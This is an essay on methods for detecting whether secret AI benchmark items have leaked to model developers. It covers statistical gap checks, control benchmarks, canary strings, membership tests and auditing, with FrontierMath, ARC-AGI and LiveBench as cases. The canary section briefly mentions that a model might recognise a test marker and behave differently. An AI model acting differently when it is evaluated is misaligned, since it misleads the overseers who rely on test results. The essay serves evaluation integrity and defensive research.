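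After a year of tests, a developer brings a new model. The evaluator runs it on 400 items that no developer has received, 200 from families it has already used and 200 from sealed families. If the model does better on the first group, its developer may have learned something about those families from the earlier tests.

The groups may also differ in difficulty, even after a random split. To correct for this, the evaluator runs the same 400 items on a reference model that can't have seen either group, such as an open-weight model published before the first test. Suppose the new model scores 74% on items from used families and 62% on sealed ones, while the reference model scores 45% and 41%. About four of the 12 points probably come from easier items, which leaves about eight that difficulty doesn't explain.

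The correction is rough when the models differ greatly in ability, because results from a reference model that fails nearly every item don't show which items are harder. If the two models' results are equally variable, the correction also makes the gap noisier whenever the correlation between their results on an item is below 0.5. Averaging several reference models helps, and it exposes nothing because they run on the evaluator's own machines.

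This comparison would miss a leak of the whole bank, such as from a break-in, because both groups would become easier. To check for one, the evaluator can compare sealed families with new ones its writers produced after the developer finished training the model.

The evaluator can also test the new model on retired items, which doesn't use up any unused ones, and compare the score with its score on fresh items from the same families. A much higher score on the retired items would suggest that the developer had recorded them and trained on them, perhaps after promising not to.

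### How small a leak the check can find

If a model gets about 70% right on both sides, the standard error of the gap between two groups of 200 is

√(0.21/200 + 0.21/200) = 4.6 points.

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the evaluator reports a leak only when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about nine points. For the check to detect a leak 80% of the time (its *power*), the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. The total is 2.8 standard errors of 4.6 points each, or about 13 points.

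If the true gap is five points, the check will find it only about one time in five. To find it 80% of the time, the evaluator would need

2 × 0.21 × (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 1,300 items on each side,

and each half of the bank has only 1,000.

These figures treat every item as independent. Correlation within families weakens the check, and it also creates a difficult choice, because supplying even one item unseals a family. The table assumes ρ = 0.1 and 200 items on each side. The used families supply four items each in every row, since the developer has already seen some of their items.

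| Sealed families in one check | Items from each | Gap found 80% of the time | Checks before the sealed families run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 15 points | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 16 points | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 points | 5 |

Twenty families seem the best compromise, since the check is almost as sensitive as with 50 and leaves 30 families sealed. Even if the evaluator ran all 1,000 items on each side, it could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. More items per family would hardly help, so an evaluator that wants a more sensitive check needs more families. It can also run each item several times, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers without exposing anything new.

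A very large leak shows up in a tiny sample. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older CodeForces programming problems and none of ten recent ones.

Most results are less clear. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of it, but Epoch AI withholds some problems and solutions. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the two parts. On Tiers 1–3, the larger and easier set, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

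The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce. But there were only 53 held-out problems against 237 others, so the standard error was about 7.5 points, and the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 21 points or more. OpenAI also had the questions, though not the solutions, for those 53 problems, so the comparison can't rule out preparation based on the questions. The Tier 4 gap is in the opposite direction. With 28 problems in one group and 20 in the other, the probability of a result this uneven by chance is about 7% by an exact test.

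An evaluator that finds no significant gap should therefore publish the range of gaps that fit its data. If it measures a gap of two points with a standard error of 4.6, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −7 to +11, so the result doesn't clear the developer.

### A control benchmark from the same field

A developer that prepares for the general format of a test may raise its model's scores on used and sealed families equally. A related benchmark can serve as a control, as it does in tests for shallow generalisation.

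The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Unlike earlier models, it dates from after the benchmark's format became public. But on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. The article suggests that Anthropic may have trained on similar puzzles, but adds that this wouldn't mean it had used the actual tasks.

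The two benchmarks may also measure somewhat different abilities, so one comparison can't show whether the bank has leaked. The evaluator will learn more by running the control alongside the main bank from the beginning. If successive models gain about equally on both for two years and then one jumps 15 points on the main bank alone, a permanent difference between the tests is unlikely to explain the jump. The control needs the same protection as the bank, and the evaluator should run it less often so that it stays useful longer.

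### Canary strings and membership tests

A canary string in the bank's files can reveal that they leaked, whether by theft or by accident. If a model can complete the string when given its beginning, it has probably trained on a copy of the files. But a developer's record of an API test contains only the prompts, so a canary that the evaluator never sent can't reveal training on that record.

The evaluator could add the canary string to every prompt. This would help an honest developer filter the items out of its training data, but a dishonest one could delete the string. The model might also recognise the string as a sign of a test and behave differently. If the string appeared only a few times in training, the model may be unable to repeat it, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that the item did not leak.

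Corrected mistakes in an answer key can serve as accidental canaries. If a model keeps giving a wrong answer that the key once listed as correct, it may have trained on the old key. The evaluator first has to rule out a natural mistake by checking whether the reference models give the same wrong answer.

*Membership tests* try to work out from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, developed one for programming benchmarks. It has three stages:

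1. The researchers fine-tune a stand-in, or "shadow", model on some items of a benchmark and keep an equal number out of its training.
2. They have it solve both groups and train a classifier to tell the groups apart. The classifier looks at how closely the code resembles the reference solution, how many automatic checks it passes and how probable the model considered its own output.
3. They give the items to the model under suspicion and apply the classifier to its answers.

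The method found more than 65% of 108 problems known to be in the training data of StarCoder-7B, an open programming model. An earlier method, which relied on probabilities alone, was right about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Most of the experiments used models with between one and three billion parameters, so the method may work differently on a commercial system. It also needs the probability of each piece of the model's output, which only some APIs provide.

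A bigger problem for a secret bank is that the evaluator has to send an item to the developer to find out whether the developer already had it. The evaluator should therefore use membership tests only on retired items.

False alarms can also hide a small leak. Suppose a developer trained on 20 of 1,000 retired items. A test that detects 65% of them would flag 13. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the clean items, it would flag another 49. The evaluator would have 62 flags, compared with the 50 expected from a model that had seen none of the items, and that difference could be chance. Training on reworded items would probably be even harder to detect.

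### How four benchmarks handle exposure

| Benchmark | What developers can see | What happens to the hidden items | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | Semi-private tasks, when their API models take the test | The Foundation reuses them until a new version replaces them, after about a year | Zero data retention agreements |
| Scale AI's private leaderboards | The prompts, once one of their models has taken the test | The company's later models normally can't enter | First-exposure rule |
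| FrontierMath | OpenAI has most problems and solutions | Epoch reuses them and keeps some problems or solutions back | The held-out part, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the rest |
| LiveBench | All questions, about a month after they enter the test | About a sixth make way for new ones at each update | Fast replacement |

According to *ARC Prize 2025*, competition entries run on the ARC Prize Foundation's fully private set without internet access, which excludes models that work only through an API. The Foundation reuses the tasks in its semi-private set many times, so it depends heavily on its retention agreements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic required data retention for the model. An evaluator that retires every item after one round could have tested it, because such an evaluator already assumes that the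 developer keeps the items.

The Foundation also tracks the gap between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can freely train on the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private ones are leaking. But on ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap. The gap can also shrink without a leak, for example when a model gets nearly everything right.

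The Foundation accepts an outside submission for ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. The semi-private set has 120 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Many honest submissions will fail the check unless the matching of the two sets removes most of this noise.

Scale AI's rule is stricter. By default, a model can join one of the company's private leaderboards only if its developer has not had a model tested on those prompts before. Scale makes exceptions for major launches when it considers the risk low, and shows those models in grey with a warning. Under a strict version of the rule, one generation of models could be ranked fairly, but the next would need a completely new test. In the worked bank, the evaluator applies the same rule to each item, so a company can keep returning as long as fresh items remain.

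Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the original 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50, though OpenAI would still receive the questions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a statement from Epoch that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, so evidence of whether OpenAI kept it has to come from the held-out problems. The 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI never received as part of the deal are better for this than the withheld solutions, although API tests expose their text too.

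White and colleagues expect LiveBench's questions to become public, so they try to replace them faster than developers can train on them. They planned to renew the whole set about every six months. Many questions use recent material, such as new film summaries or competition problems. The benchmark's files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, include a release date for each question, so anyone can compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training. A one-month delay in publication keeps new questions off the web but doesn't hide them from a developer whose model takes the test through an API.

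### Checking items that outsiders can't read

A secret bank can contain mistakes for a long time before anyone finds them. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and says that every model's score rose after the update, while the rankings stayed similar.

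Anyone who suspects a wrong answer in a public benchmark can check it. But outsiders can't reproduce the results of a private test, study the errors or confirm that the models haven't seen the items, as Truong and colleagues point out about Scale AI's leaderboards. An evaluator can publish examples, as Epoch did with 12 FrontierMath problems, but readers can't tell whether the examples are typical.

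Independent auditors can replace some of this checking. If faults are as common as they were in FrontierMath, a small random sample will almost always include some faulty items, but the auditor still has to recognise them. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so checking even ten takes a lot of specialist time. The evaluator can direct some of that effort to items on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the answer key. Finding these items exposes nothing new, because the evaluator already has the models' answers.

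An auditor also needs permission to read the items. Epoch needs OpenAI's written consent before it can show anyone else the problems that OpenAI commissioned, which gives a tested company a say in who may audit the test. An evaluator that accepts money from a developer should insist on the right to choose its auditors.

The ARC Prize Foundation has a panel of three academics who review its scoring, data security and publication rules, but not every result. This oversight is useful, but a sound process can still produce a bad item. For the worked bank, an auditor could draw a random sample from both the used and the sealed families, read it on the evaluator's machines, and rerun the leak check calculations. The evaluator should add the auditor's name to the log of everyone who has seen those items.

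Outsiders can check the rest after retirement. The evaluator shouldn't publish a retired item while it still uses others from the same family, because every developer could then study the method. If each test takes two items from every open family, the evaluator can't publish a family of 20 until after the tenth test. Using five whole families at a time would make the scores less precise, but it would let the evaluator publish all 100 items, with their answer keys, after every round.
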